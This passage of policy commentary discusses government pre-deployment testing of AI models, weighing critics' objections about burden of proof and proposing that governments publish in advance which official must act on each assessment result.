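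Who bears the burden of proof depends on how a government writes its method. If a model may launch before the assessor has finished, the public carries the risk, as the critics say. If a missing or unresolved result delays the launch, the developer has to supply the evidence. Even this rule covers only the threats that somebody thought to test, so it would not satisfy people who believe developers should stop building more capable models.

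The critics' case is therefore strongest against voluntary testing whose results stay private and require nobody to act, which describes much of the American government's testing today. It is weaker as a reason to stop testing, because a law that delays dangerous models needs a way to identify them. Governments could answer much of the objection by publishing, before each assessment, which official must respond to each possible result and by when.
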